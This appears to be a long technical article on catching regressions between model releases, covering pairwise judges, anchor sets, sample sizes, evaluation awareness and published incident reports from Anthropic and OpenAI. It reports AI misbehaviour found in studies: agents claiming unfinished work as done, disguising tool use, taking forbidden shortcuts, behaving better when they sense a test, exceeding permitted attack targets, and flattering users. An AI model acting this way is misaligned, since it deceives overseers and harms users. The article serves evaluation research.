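Losing the ability to tell better versions from worse ones is especially dangerous for a non-inferiority gate. *Through the looking glass*, an article on clinical trials, explains that a trial that cannot distinguish effective treatments from ineffective ones can still produce a positive non-inferiority result, because it finds no difference.

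The way the developer counts ties can determine whether a candidate passes a release test. Suppose a new judge calls 950 of 1,000 pairs a tie and gives the candidate 20 wins and 30 losses. If each tie counts as half a win, the candidate scores 49.5%, with a 95% interval from about 48.8% to 50.2%, and passes a 45% limit. If only the decisive pairs count, it scores 40%, with an interval from about 26% to 54%, which includes the limit, so the result is undecided. Under either rule, if ties suddenly rise, the developer should stop the test until they have checked that the judge can still catch a planted regression.

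*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) provides direct evidence on pairwise verdicts. The study used three sets of response pairs, with 3,310 usable pairs in total, and a smaller set of single answers. The judges were four sizes of Qwen3, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and four successive MiniMax releases, from M2 to M2.7.

Accuracy improved reliably only between the smallest Qwen3 model and the next size up, and only on two of the three pairwise sets. On LLMBar, it rose from 46% to 62%. On PandaLM, a set of everyday instructions, the largest Qwen3 model was right on 77% of pairs and the smallest on 78%. Each MiniMax release scored within 2.2 points of the previous one on every pairwise set, and none of these differences was statistically significant.

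Two judges with similar accuracy can give different results. If each is right on 85% of pairs but their errors fall on different pairs, they can disagree on up to 30% of them. If one judge's errors mostly favour the candidate and the other's mostly favour the baseline, their win shares for the same responses will be very different. A newer judge still needs the usual checks. MiniMax M2.7, for example, changed 14.7% of its LLMBar verdicts when researchers swapped the order of the responses.

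The software around the judge can change the results too. Yang and colleagues had two judges debate each pair and found large gains in accuracy, but the program had counted the judges' unreadable first-round answers as votes for response A. It hadn't saved the original answers, so the researchers couldn't tell how much of the gain came from the debate.

### Telling a changed judge from a changed model

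A commercial judge can change without notice, so the developer may not know that an audit is due. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes a continuous check for products that use a judge to score live responses. The current judge regularly rescores an anchor set of fixed, human-labelled responses. Changes to the product can't affect those responses, so if their scores move, the judge has changed. If the product's scores fall while the anchor scores stay the same, the product has probably got worse.

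A change in the judge affects both the product scores and the anchor scores, and the product alarm may go off first. After a product alarm, the method therefore waits for a set number of further items before attributing the change to the product. If the anchor alarm goes off within that window, the method attributes the change to the judge.

Li tested this by replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge, and the method correctly identified a changed judge in all 60 runs. A stricter judge prompt was harder to identify because it also lowered the product's scores. With a window of 300 items, the method attributed the drop to the judge in 110 of 120 such runs, and on a second dataset it did so in all 240. A common alternative, repeating an ordinary significance test whenever a new score arrives, raised a false alarm in 75% of runs in which nothing had changed.

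A release test makes this easier, because the developer can run the whole anchor set before looking at the candidate's results. The anchors should be pairs of stored responses with human verdicts. Detecting a small change takes more anchors with pairwise verdicts than with scores, because a verdict contains less information. Using scores out of 1,000, Sunkavalli could detect four of the five version changes by rescoring just 20 essays. If two pairwise judges disagree on 20% of pairs, detecting a 10-point shift in the win share 80% of the time takes about 155 pairs, and a 5-point shift takes about 625. An audit of 200 calls covers only 50 pairs if both judges see each pair in both orders.

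### Replacing the baseline or the judge

The following procedure keeps results comparable when the developer has to replace either one:

1. Build the anchor set in advance. It should contain stored response pairs from several releases, human verdicts on them, and some planted faults of the kind that the gate must catch. Nobody should tune a model or a judge prompt on these pairs.

2. Save everything that affects the result. For the judge, this means the exact version, the prompt, the settings, the original answers, and the rules for ties and unreadable answers. For the baseline, save several responses per prompt as well as the model itself where possible, since a provider may withdraw it.

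3. Change only the judge or only the baseline at any one release. If both have to change, replace the judge first and use it to rejudge the stored responses from the last release before touching the baseline.

4. Before switching judges, run the old and new judges on the anchor set in both orders, and run the old one twice to measure its noise. Reject the new judge if it returns mostly ties or misses the planted faults. If the two judges disagree more often than the old one disagrees with itself, use the human verdicts to see which is right. If the provider has already withdrawn the old judge, its saved verdicts can take its place.

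5. Rejudge the last release with the new judge. Suppose the old judge gave that release a win share of 48%, and the new one gives it 44% on the same responses. If the next candidate then scores 45%, it hasn't lost 3 points because of anything in the model. The developer should start a new series of results at 44%. With a 45% limit, the new judge would also not have passed the last release, so people need to review a sample of the disputed pairs before the gate is used again.

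6. Before switching baselines, compare the new one directly with the old one, using the same judge and prompts. Test at least one candidate against both, and check that the three win shares fit together.

7. Keep one older baseline for measuring total loss, and give it its own limit. Replace it when nearly every candidate beats it, but only with a version that people have reviewed and that is at least as good in every important slice. If a version that has already lost ground takes its place, the next series of small losses starts from a lower standard.

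## The test prompts and the behaviour they bring out

Even a reliable judge and a well-chosen baseline can't reveal a regression that no test prompt brings out. In the refund example, the false promise appeared only because a customer asked about a kettle bought 45 days ago. If every customer in the test had asked within 30 days of purchase, both versions would have correctly approved the refunds, and the judge would have had no error to find.

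Adding more prompts of the same kind helps catch a rare fault, but only if prompts of that kind can create the conditions for it.

### How many prompts a rare fault needs

If a fault occurs in a share p of responses, the chance of seeing it at least once in n independent prompts is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

| Share of responses with the fault | 500 prompts | 3,000 prompts | 30,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
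| 1 in 100 | 99% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 39% | 95% | Nearly 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5% | 26% | 95% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.5% | 3% | 26% |

*Chance that the fault appears at least once.*

A test of 500 prompts has about a 95% chance of missing a fault that affects 1 in 10,000 responses. A service that sends a million responses a day would produce that fault about 100 times a day.

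The same formula gives an upper bound on the true failure rate when no failures occur in n prompts. The 95% bound is the value of p for which (1 − p)^n = 0.05, or about 3/n. After 500 prompts without a failure, the true rate could still be as high as 0.6%, or about 1 in 167.

A single sighting of a fault doesn't show that it is a regression either, because the baseline may have it too. Suppose the baseline fails on 1 prompt in 10,000 and the candidate fails on 2 in 10,000, never on the same prompt. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, a sign test needs about 68 prompts on which exactly one version fails, according to its sample-size formula. Only about 3 prompts in 10,000 are of this kind, so the test needs roughly 230,000 prompts in total.

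These calculations assume that the test prompts are a random sample of what users send. A developer who writes 30,000 questions about refunds requested within the time limit learns nothing about how the model handles late requests, even if the test finds no failures.

### Two incidents at Anthropic

Anthropic has published accounts of two periods when users noticed a decline that its own tests had missed. It did not describe those tests as pairwise judging in either account, so the incidents show problems with test coverage and sensitivity, not errors by a pairwise judge.

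Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes the earlier incident. On August 5, 2025, a routing fault began sending some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for a longer context window, which is the amount of text a model can take in at once. The fault affected about 0.8% of requests at first. A routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers later raised that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31.

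A test of 500 prompts sent through the same servers would have hit the initial fault about four times. Even if all four misrouted responses had lost their comparisons, the win share among some 300 decisive pairs would have fallen only from 50% to about 49%. At a rate of 16%, the fault would have affected about 80 responses, and the win share could have fallen below 40%. But a release test normally runs before a new model goes out, and this fault spread through a change to traffic, when there was no new model to test.

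The misrouting also affected some users more than others, because once a request had gone to the wrong server, follow-up requests were likely to go there too. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one misrouted message, while others saw normal performance.

Two more bugs followed in late August. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English prompts. The other sometimes removed the most probable next word from consideration, but only for certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests a server processes together). The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. A developer who tests on separate servers, or sends prompts one at a time, may never trigger such a bug.

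Anthropic also says its evaluations missed the decline because they were too noisy and because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. A final answer can look fine even if the model made a mistake along the way. The company responded by building more sensitive evaluations and deciding to run quality checks continuously on its production systems.

The second incident came in March and April 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces it to three changes in the software around the model, rather than to the model's weights.

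On March 26, Anthropic changed how Claude Code resumed sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. The software was meant to delete Claude's older reasoning once, to save time and money. Because of a bug, it deleted that reasoning on every later turn as well, so Claude seemed forgetful and repeated itself. The bug got through code reviews, automated tests and internal use, and an unrelated change to the display suppressed it in most command-line sessions. Engineers took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. Ordinary test prompts would not have revealed the bug, however many were run, because a test session doesn't normally sit idle for an hour before the next message.

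On April 16, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt that told Claude to keep its text between tool calls to 25 words and its final responses to 100, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no regression, because the chosen evaluations did not cover the tasks that the line harmed. When engineers later ran a broader set of evaluations and removed lines from the prompt one at a time, one evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. They withdrew the instruction on April 20.

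The remaining change came on March 4, when Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default amount of reasoning from high to medium. Its evaluations had shown slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits on most tasks, and Anthropic judged the trade-off worthwhile. Users complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent, so Anthropic reversed the decision on April 7. More test prompts wouldn't have helped, because Anthropic had misjudged how large a loss users would accept.

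Anthropic now plans to run a broad test suite for every system prompt change to Claude Code, and to have more of its staff use the exact public build. If a change might reduce intelligence, Anthropic will also release it gradually and monitor it for longer. A pairwise test can do the equivalent by sending prompts through the full product instead of calling the model directly, and by including sessions that users have paused and resumed.

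### Hand-written, adversarial and production prompts

| Source of prompts | What it is good for | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Written by hand or by a model | Known requirements, such as the 30-day refund limit | Situations that the writers didn't think of |
| Adversarial, meaning chosen or written to provoke failures | Rare but severe failures | How often a failure occurs in normal use |
| Drawn from production, meaning real users' conversations | Ordinary use and its common faults | Very rare failures, and uses that only the new version will attract |

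*Strengths and weaknesses of three kinds of test prompts.*

Each of the three kinds of prompt should have its own win share. If a developer mixes 400 ordinary prompts with 100 adversarial ones, the adversarial prompts count for 20% of the combined win share, even though they may be a tiny fraction of actual use.

Even a random sample of real requests can contain too few of the rarer kinds to test them. If refunds make up 2% of traffic, 500 random prompts will include only about 10 refund questions, which is far too few. The developer can instead sample 200 refund questions separately, report their result on its own, and weight refunds at 2% in the overall figure.

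OpenAI tested how well production prompts predict a new model's behaviour. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) introduces a method called Deployment Simulation, and the full study is by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. It works as follows:

1. Take a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
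2. Have the candidate write the next response, in an environment as close as possible to the real product.
3. Search the new responses automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Fix a grader prompt for each known fault, and use it to measure how often the fault occurs.
5. After the release, apply the same graders to the new model's real conversations and compare the rates with the forecast.

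The study used about 1.3 million conversations with four versions of ChatGPT's reasoning model (GPT-5 to GPT-5.4) between August 2025 and March 2026. The researchers removed identifying details and used only conversations from people who allowed it. They tracked 20 kinds of fault in GPT-5.4, including hateful content, invented facts and false claims about tools.

The comparison was OpenAI's existing adversarial set, Challenging Prompts, which consists of real prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. It covers only disallowed content, such as hate or extremism. Across three releases, the real rate of a kind of disallowed content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. Deployment Simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them and Challenging Prompts in 7.

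Three of the adversarial set's six misses involved extremism. No version failed on any of the set's extremism prompts, so the set showed no change, while the failure rate in real use went from 0.1 to 2.0, then to 0.8 and 4.6 per 100,000 responses. These rates are based on few cases, especially for the earlier models. When the researchers also included the smaller changes, the gap between the methods narrowed to 20 versus 16 correct directions out of 27.

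The forecasts for GPT-5.4 were much less consistent than the headline result suggests.

| Fault | GPT-5.2 in real use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Claiming to have finished work that it hadn't | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
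| Presenting invented facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

*Selected faults per 100,000 responses, from Williams and colleagues.*

The method correctly predicted that false claims about tools would triple. Its worst error was underestimating calculator hacking 21-fold. In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had run a search. The method predicted that the rate would fall sharply, but it more than tripled.

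Overall, the forecasts were no better than assuming that every rate would stay as it was with GPT-5.2. They were closer for 11 of the 20 faults, but their average error on the study's main measure was not lower (p = 0.66). Many rates barely changed between the two versions, so assuming no change was often nearly right. The rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 for 11 faults, and Deployment Simulation was closer for 8 of these. Developers most need to know about these larger changes, but nobody can tell before the release which faults they will affect.

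The forecasts also weren't made strictly before the release. Williams and colleagues improved the simulation after GPT-5.4 came out, but before they looked at the data from its real use. After seeing that data, they made a correction that strengthened the adversarial baseline.

To find the source of the errors, the researchers ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own deployment and compared the results with its actual behaviour there. The largest errors came mainly from differences between the simulation and the real product, not from changes in what users asked. With a perfect simulation, the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold instead of 21-fold. The researchers suspect that the software they used to generate responses differed from the production software, a problem they say they have since fixed.

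This result matters for any developer who compares a candidate's new responses with the baseline's stored ones. If the baseline's responses came from the real product and the candidate's came from a test environment, the judge's preferences may reflect differences between the environments. Running both versions in the same environment is safer, as is including the baseline's stored responses in an A/A test.

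### Counting faults instead of picking winners

Deployment Simulation has a grader read one response at a time instead of giving pairwise verdicts. The grader decides whether each response contains a particular fault, and the developer compares the fault rates.

For faults that a developer can define, counting them has several advantages over asking which response is better. A count reveals faults that both versions share, and a warmer tone can't offset a severe fault. The developer can also check a forecast fault rate against real use after the release, but can't check a win share that way unless the old version keeps answering the same requests.

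The disadvantage is that each grader checks for only one fault. A response that is slightly vaguer or less well organised than the baseline's may contain none of the 20 faults, although a pairwise judge could easily detect the decline. The automatic search in step 3 helps to find new kinds of misbehaviour, but the evidence for this is limited. Calculator hacking, which appeared with GPT-5.1, was the only significant new kind the researchers knew of in the period they studied. They established only in retrospect that a search of simulated responses would have found it.

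Grader errors also matter more when faults are rare. A grader that wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 good responses adds about 100 false cases per 100,000, which is more than the true rate of most faults in the study. Using the same grader for both versions doesn't solve this if one version's style sets off more false alarms.

Even a very large sample can miss rare behaviour. OpenAI says its experiments can't be expected to measure behaviour rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues set the threshold for new kinds of misbehaviour at about 1 in 35,000, even with 700,000 conversations. By the 3/n rule, a sample of that size would probably contain at least one case of something as rare as 1 in 230,000, but they assumed that an automatic search would need ten cases to reliably notice a new pattern, and they allowed for up to ten patterns.

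Adversarial tests are therefore still needed to catch severe, rare failures. In September 2026, OpenAI was still comparing GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on difficult requests from production and from people trying to provoke harmful answers.

The two approaches can use the same material. A developer can have both versions continue the same real conversations, then count the known faults in each response and show the pairs to a judge to look for a general decline.

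### Old prompts, new prompts and public data

Reusing the same prompts makes releases comparable, but users' requests change. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical fault often varied more from week to week within one deployment than between successive models. Updates to the system prompt may explain part of that variation. A developer can keep one fixed set of prompts for long-term comparison and draw a fresh set for each release, then have the new model and the baseline answer both sets.

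A small company may not have enough traffic for this, or may lack permission to use it. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tests a public substitute, WildChat, which contains a million conversations that users agreed to share in 2023 and 2024 in exchange for free access to older OpenAI models. The researchers had five newer models rewrite the last response in about 100,000 of these conversations, then compared the rates of 19 kinds of fault in the rewritten responses with the rates in real use.

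The predictions were rough but useful. About 95% of them were within a factor of 11 of the real rate, and the most common faults were about 10,000 times as frequent as the rarest. In the main study, which covered three of the models, the average error was 2.44-fold with WildChat and 1.75-fold with recent production data. Predictions based on WildChat were right about which of two models would have the lower rate of a fault 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so they are a weak basis for a decision about a single fault.

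It did much worse on faults linked to tool use and longer tasks, where the errors were about 37 times as large as for other faults. The conversations are a poor match for such work because about two thirds have at most two user messages and 3% are just a greeting.

Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to rank models from four companies, with GPT-5.4 checking for any misaligned behaviour. On the 11 models that both methods covered, the ranking almost exactly matched one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for generating artificial conversations that probe for serious misbehaviour. This may be because both methods mostly measure general quality. If so, two very different sets of prompts can produce similar rankings and still both miss a specific regression.

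### Long conversations

In a conversation, the two versions stop receiving the same input once their first answers differ. Suppose a customer complains about a kettle, and the baseline asks for an order number while the candidate asks what is wrong with it. The customer's next message will be different in each conversation, so a judge who compares the second answers is comparing responses to different messages.

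One solution is to fix the conversation up to a certain point and compare only the next response, as Deployment Simulation does. This keeps the comparison fair, but the earlier answers come from the baseline, so a candidate that forgets instructions or gradually starts to flatter the user continues from good answers it might not have given itself. Williams and colleagues say that simulating several turns didn't meaningfully improve their forecasts in early experiments. But they were counting faults in single responses, so the finding may not hold for problems that build up over time, such as the forgetfulness in Claude Code.

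The alternative is to let each version hold a complete conversation with a simulated user, which is another language model with instructions about what the customer wants. The judge then compares the two conversations, or code checks whether each one ended with the right result. This can reveal problems that build up over several turns, but it also adds noise, because the simulated customer may mention the purchase date at once in one conversation and never mention it in another. The developer therefore needs several conversations per scenario. Comparing complete conversations also makes it harder to see where the losing version went wrong.

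A sensible test includes both fixed conversations, to compare how the versions respond to the same situation, and complete ones, to see which situations each version's earlier replies lead to.

### Agent runs

The same problem is more serious for agents, because a single run can include hundreds of tool calls and each call can change what comes next. Small differences can also add up over a run. Suppose one version makes a fatal mistake in 1% of steps and another in 2%. A comparison of single steps would barely distinguish them, but the first would complete 37% of 100-step runs and the second 13%. The real gap is often smaller, since an agent can notice and correct a mistake.

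If a developer reruns an old task on live systems, the files and websites may have changed, and an untested candidate could leak data or delete something. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model, the tool simulator, invent the result of each tool call. They tested this on about 120,000 runs in which OpenAI employees had used GPT-5.4 for coding, with GPT-5.5 as the candidate.

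To make the results realistic, they gave the simulator:

- the original run, so that an identical call could get an identical result, including any temporary failure
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it could run commands
- a searchable collection of real tool calls and their results
- read-only access to network services

GPT-5.4 judged realism through pairwise comparisons. It was given a real continuation and a simulated one in random order and had to say which was real. It chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

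That result is impressive, but an average over many runs can hide the hard cases. The original run is less useful once the candidate takes a very different path, and such runs are the most likely to contain new behaviour. The researchers also had the full state of the code for every run they used, which many developers won't have.

Some failures appear only over long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work on its own for very long stretches. During limited internal use, it behaved in unwanted ways that the pre-release evaluations hadn't caught. OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new evaluations. Improving the model's results on these also made it behave more safely in real use, which supports adding every serious incident to the test prompts.

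Other agent faults are common enough for an ordinary test. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found that agents severely misrepresented their success in about 2% of them. In one session, an agent reported it had converted a set of tests, although it had deleted one it couldn't convert. A judge who saw only the final message would have had no reason to doubt it, so the judge needs the record of what each agent did.

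At a rate of 2%, a test of 500 sessions would contain about 10 such cases. That is enough to show the problem exists but not to compare versions reliably. If the rate doubled to 4% and the two versions failed in different sessions, the developer would need about 1,100 sessions for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

### When the candidate knows that it is a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition or suspicion that someone is testing it. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its results will be too favourable. In a comparison, this effect would largely cancel out if both versions recognised tests equally often and reacted in the same way. If the candidate recognises more tests than the baseline, the comparison becomes biased.

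Suppose a version recognises a share a of the test prompts. Then:

failure rate in the test = a × failure rate when it recognises a test + (1 − a) × failure rate in real use

| | Recognises the test | Fails when it recognises a test | Fails in real use | Fails in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 20% | 2% | 10% | 8.4% |
| Candidate that is equally good | 60% | 2% | 10% | 5.2% |
| Candidate that is worse | 60% | 2% | 13% | 6.4% |

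*Invented example, assuming that failures on unrecognised prompts are as common as in real use.*

The equally good candidate and the one that fails 30% more often in real use both look much better than the baseline. Neither a perfect judge nor more prompts would correct this.

Recent models recognise tests more often. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more than earlier models had, with only modest effects on its behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites rates from the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, the document in which Anthropic reports the model's safety tests. Based on the model's internal activity, the card links awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of audit transcripts. The rate was 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5.

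If awareness had the same effect as in the invented example, a rise from 35% to 43% would lower the measured failure rate by only about 0.6 points. But cheema points out that the system card doesn't report how much awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction, so nobody outside the company can correct for it.

Versions can also differ in how they react to a test they recognise. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) ran two Claude versions on a task that tempted them to cheat, with and without an opening line that called the task a benchmark of agent behaviour.

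| | Without the line | With the line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |
| Improvement | 23 points | 46 points |

*Share of runs in which the model took a forbidden shortcut, from peralice.*

The newer version cheated less in both cases, but one sentence doubled its apparent improvement. This was a quick experiment with a single task, and peralice calls the results very tentative. But it shows why a developer can't assume awareness affects both versions equally.

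Researchers can also test the effect by suppressing the internal signals that a model associates with tests. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a speaker describes results from the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Suppressing some of these signals made the model mention tests less and misbehave more, which moved it closer to its predecessor, Sonnet 4. Part of the measured improvement may therefore have depended on the model recognising the test. The results don't show how much, because suppressing a signal can also disturb other abilities.

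OpenAI built a test in which an agent faces a difficult or impossible task and might go beyond the target it has permission to attack. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in production, did so in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra in none. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings, and that readers should consider it together with the findings on evaluation awareness. The drop is large enough to suggest a real change in behaviour in this test, but it doesn't show that the rate in real use fell from 48% to zero.

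Knowing that it is being tested doesn't always make a model look better. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared six models in agent safety tests and in similar real situations, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured did. Correct and wrong descriptions shifted its success rate in opposite directions. A candidate that often misjudges a test's purpose could therefore appear to have regressed when it hasn't.

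Prompts drawn from real use reduce the problem because they look less like tests. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations as tests or real use. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with 99% to 100% of the items in conventional evaluations. Those items had obvious features, such as exam-style questions or a request to write a file called "solution.py". The comparison covers only GPT-5.2 in ordinary chat, and newer models may detect subtler signs.

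A developer can check for this bias by running both versions on the same prompts with and without a line announcing a test. If the gap between the versions changes, the original result may also depend on whether they recognised the test. A stable gap is weaker evidence, because a version that already recognised the test won't react to the announcement. The developer can also measure how often each version mentions being tested, but a model may recognise a test without saying so. The most direct check is to grade a sample of the candidate's responses from a limited release and compare the fault rates with those in the test. Hsu and Arnesen say that OpenAI has begun to track this difference.

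## Which regressions a judge can see in the responses

Suppose a test prompt has brought out a fault in the candidate, so the judge has the faulty response in front of it. Whether the candidate loses the comparison depends on the kind of fault. Regressions fall into five classes:

- Plain faults are obvious from a single response. The candidate breaks a required format or refuses a harmless request.
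- Liked faults are just as visible, but readers enjoy them. The main example is flattery.
- Unconfirmed faults can't be settled by reading alone. A stated fact may be false, or a program may crash when someone runs it.
- Habits show only across many responses. The candidate overuses a phrase or gives less varied answers.
- Hidden faults leave no trace in the text. The candidate makes an unspoken assumption about the user, for example.

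A simple formula shows how these classes affect the win share. Let f be the share of prompts on which the candidate has the fault, and let q be the chance that it wins those comparisons anyway. If the two versions are otherwise equal and every pair has a winner, then:

win share = 0.5 + f × (q − 0.5)

| Candidate's chance of winning despite the fault (q) | Fault in 5% of responses | Fault in 20% | Fault in 50% |
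|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (the judge usually objects) | 48% | 42% | 30% |
| 40% (the judge sometimes objects) | 49.5% | 48% | 45% |
| 50% (the judge doesn't notice) | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 80% (the judge likes the fault) | 51.5% | 56% | 65% |

*Win shares calculated from the formula.*

If q is 50%, adding prompts can't reveal the regression. If q is above 50%, the regression looks like an improvement. Even an obvious fault lowers the candidate's win rate by only 2 points if it affects 5% of responses, and a test with 300 decisive pairs would usually miss a drop that small.

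### Plain faults

Judges recognise refusals well when asked about them directly. In *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026), GPT-4o labelled responses as full compliance, full refusal or partial refusal, and agreed with human labels in 248 of 250 cases. Both disagreements were about whether a refusal was full or partial. Asking which response is better is a less dependable way to catch refusals, because a judge that considers the request risky may prefer the version that refused.

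A judge can miss format errors completely. *MAWILE* (Hassell, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026) tested judges by planting faults in responses. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash graded 250 MT-Bench conversations from 1 to 10, it detected none of the planted format violations, although it was much better at detecting unmet requirements. If software processes the model's output, a missing bracket in JSON, a common format for passing data between programs, can stop an order from going through even if a reader would barely notice it.

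Programmed checks suit such rules better. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, propose that developers write down the required behaviour, group the test prompts by risk and give each group its own threshold. In their example, a coding assistant has to meet each threshold separately, so better database code can't make up for invalid output. More than 95% of the database code has to pass its tests, all structured output has to be valid, and no program may break a security rule.

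The test covered seven Claude models and 25 prompts, with each prompt run three to five times. Database and authentication code stayed mostly stable, but structured output changed more. Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript instead of Python, Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in extra data, and some models added explanations when the prompt asked for code only. Any of these changes could break a product that expects a fixed format.

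The trial was small, and the researchers ran it by hand through a web interface that didn't let them hold the exact model version constant. One of Sonnet 4's database functions passed every test one day and failed a test the next. Chishti and colleagues suspect the provider made an unannounced change, but random variation between responses could also explain it.

Programmed checks can also compare a model's answers to two forms of the same input. *Alteron* (Hossain, Chowdhury and Fuad, 2026) does this with classifiers, models that sort text into categories. For example, adding spaces to a sentence shouldn't change its category. The tool takes inputs that both versions of a classifier get right, alters them, and measures how often each version still behaves as expected.

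After one retraining, a classifier's accuracy rose from 46% to 73%, but the share of its answers that stayed the same when spaces were added to the input fell from 69% to 45%. Across three updates, the tool flagged 16 regressions in 81 comparisons, and 11 of them were serious enough to block a release. A shop could test its assistant similarly by adding a typo to the refund question and checking that the answer still gives a 30-day limit.

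### Liked faults and the GPT-4o rollback

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably more sycophantic, or too eager to please users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

OpenAI had tested the update in several ways before the release:

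- Offline evaluations used fixed sets of prompts to test mathematics, coding, chat and personality. The results generally looked good.
- Safety evaluations that could block a launch focused mostly on direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI also tested answers on high-stakes topics such as suicide and health.
- Expert testers spent time talking to the model. Some were concerned about its tone and style, and some said that it felt slightly off, but the testing didn't explicitly flag sycophancy.
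- A small number of users tried the update in A/B tests, which compare two versions in live use. These tests measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. The users seemed to like the new version.

OpenAI launched an update that had good results, despite misgivings from a few testers. By Sunday, April 27, after two days of monitoring, it was clear that the model wasn't behaving as intended. OpenAI changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

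The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when OpenAI tested them separately. One of them rewarded the model during training for responses that users were likely to give a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI also blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

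The preference test couldn't catch this regression because it measured much the same thing the training had rewarded. Users liked the responses, so the update did well. If a candidate flatters users in 10% of its responses and wins 80% of those comparisons and half of the rest, its win share rises to 53%. A larger test would only have made OpenAI more confident that the update was an improvement.

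The harm can also come long after the user has compared the responses side by side and chosen a favourite. Someone who is told that a reckless business plan is brilliant may be delighted with the answer and regret it only after losing their savings.

OpenAI's account describes users' preferences, so the incident isn't direct evidence about model judges. But a model judge might have favoured sycophancy even more than users did. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), language model evaluators favoured sycophantic responses about 75% to 85% of the time, while people did so about 50% of the time.

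A developer could have measured this fault directly by asking a judge about each response, "Does this response praise or agree with the user without good reason?" Suppose the judge answers yes for 10 of the baseline's 500 responses and 50 of the candidate's 500. Chance would almost never produce such a large difference, so the regression would be clear even if the candidate also had the higher win share.

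OpenAI did not test for sycophancy in its release process, although its researchers were already studying related problems such as emotional reliance. After the rollback, it began adding a sycophancy evaluation. It also committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good, and to giving more weight to hands-on testing.

Judges differ on how much agreement with the user is too much, so the measured rate of sycophancy depends on the judge. This matters less when the same judge assesses both versions, because the direction of a difference can be much more stable than the rate. In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), three judges graded 14,201 pairs of responses from two collections of human preferences. They flagged between 31% and 42% of responses as inappropriately agreeable and agreed only moderately on individual responses (kappa of 0.39 to 0.52).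 But in every dataset, all three found the preferred responses more agreeable than the rejected ones.

A targeted question works only if someone has thought of the fault beforehand. The expert testers were useful because they noticed that something was wrong before anyone had identified the fault. A developer who hears that a candidate "feels off" can ask the testers for examples, use them to write a specific question, and ask the judge that question before the release.

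### Faults that reading can't confirm

A judge that only reads a program has to predict what it will do. In *ReCatcher*, Abbassi, da Silva and colleagues (2025) compared such predictions with the results of running the code. They asked CodeLlama, an open-weight coding model, and a fine-tuned version of it to solve 164 programming problems ten times each. GPT-4o-mini then read each program and its test cases, without running them, and decided whether the program was correct.

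The judge caught only 40% of the incorrect programs. One that it missed was supposed to list every prefix of a word ("c", "ca" and "cat" for "cat"), but also returned an empty string. The judge read the code and the tests, accurately described how the code worked, and still called it correct. Overall, the judge's verdicts showed a 3.0% regression in the fine-tuned version, but running the code showed a 1.95% improvement.

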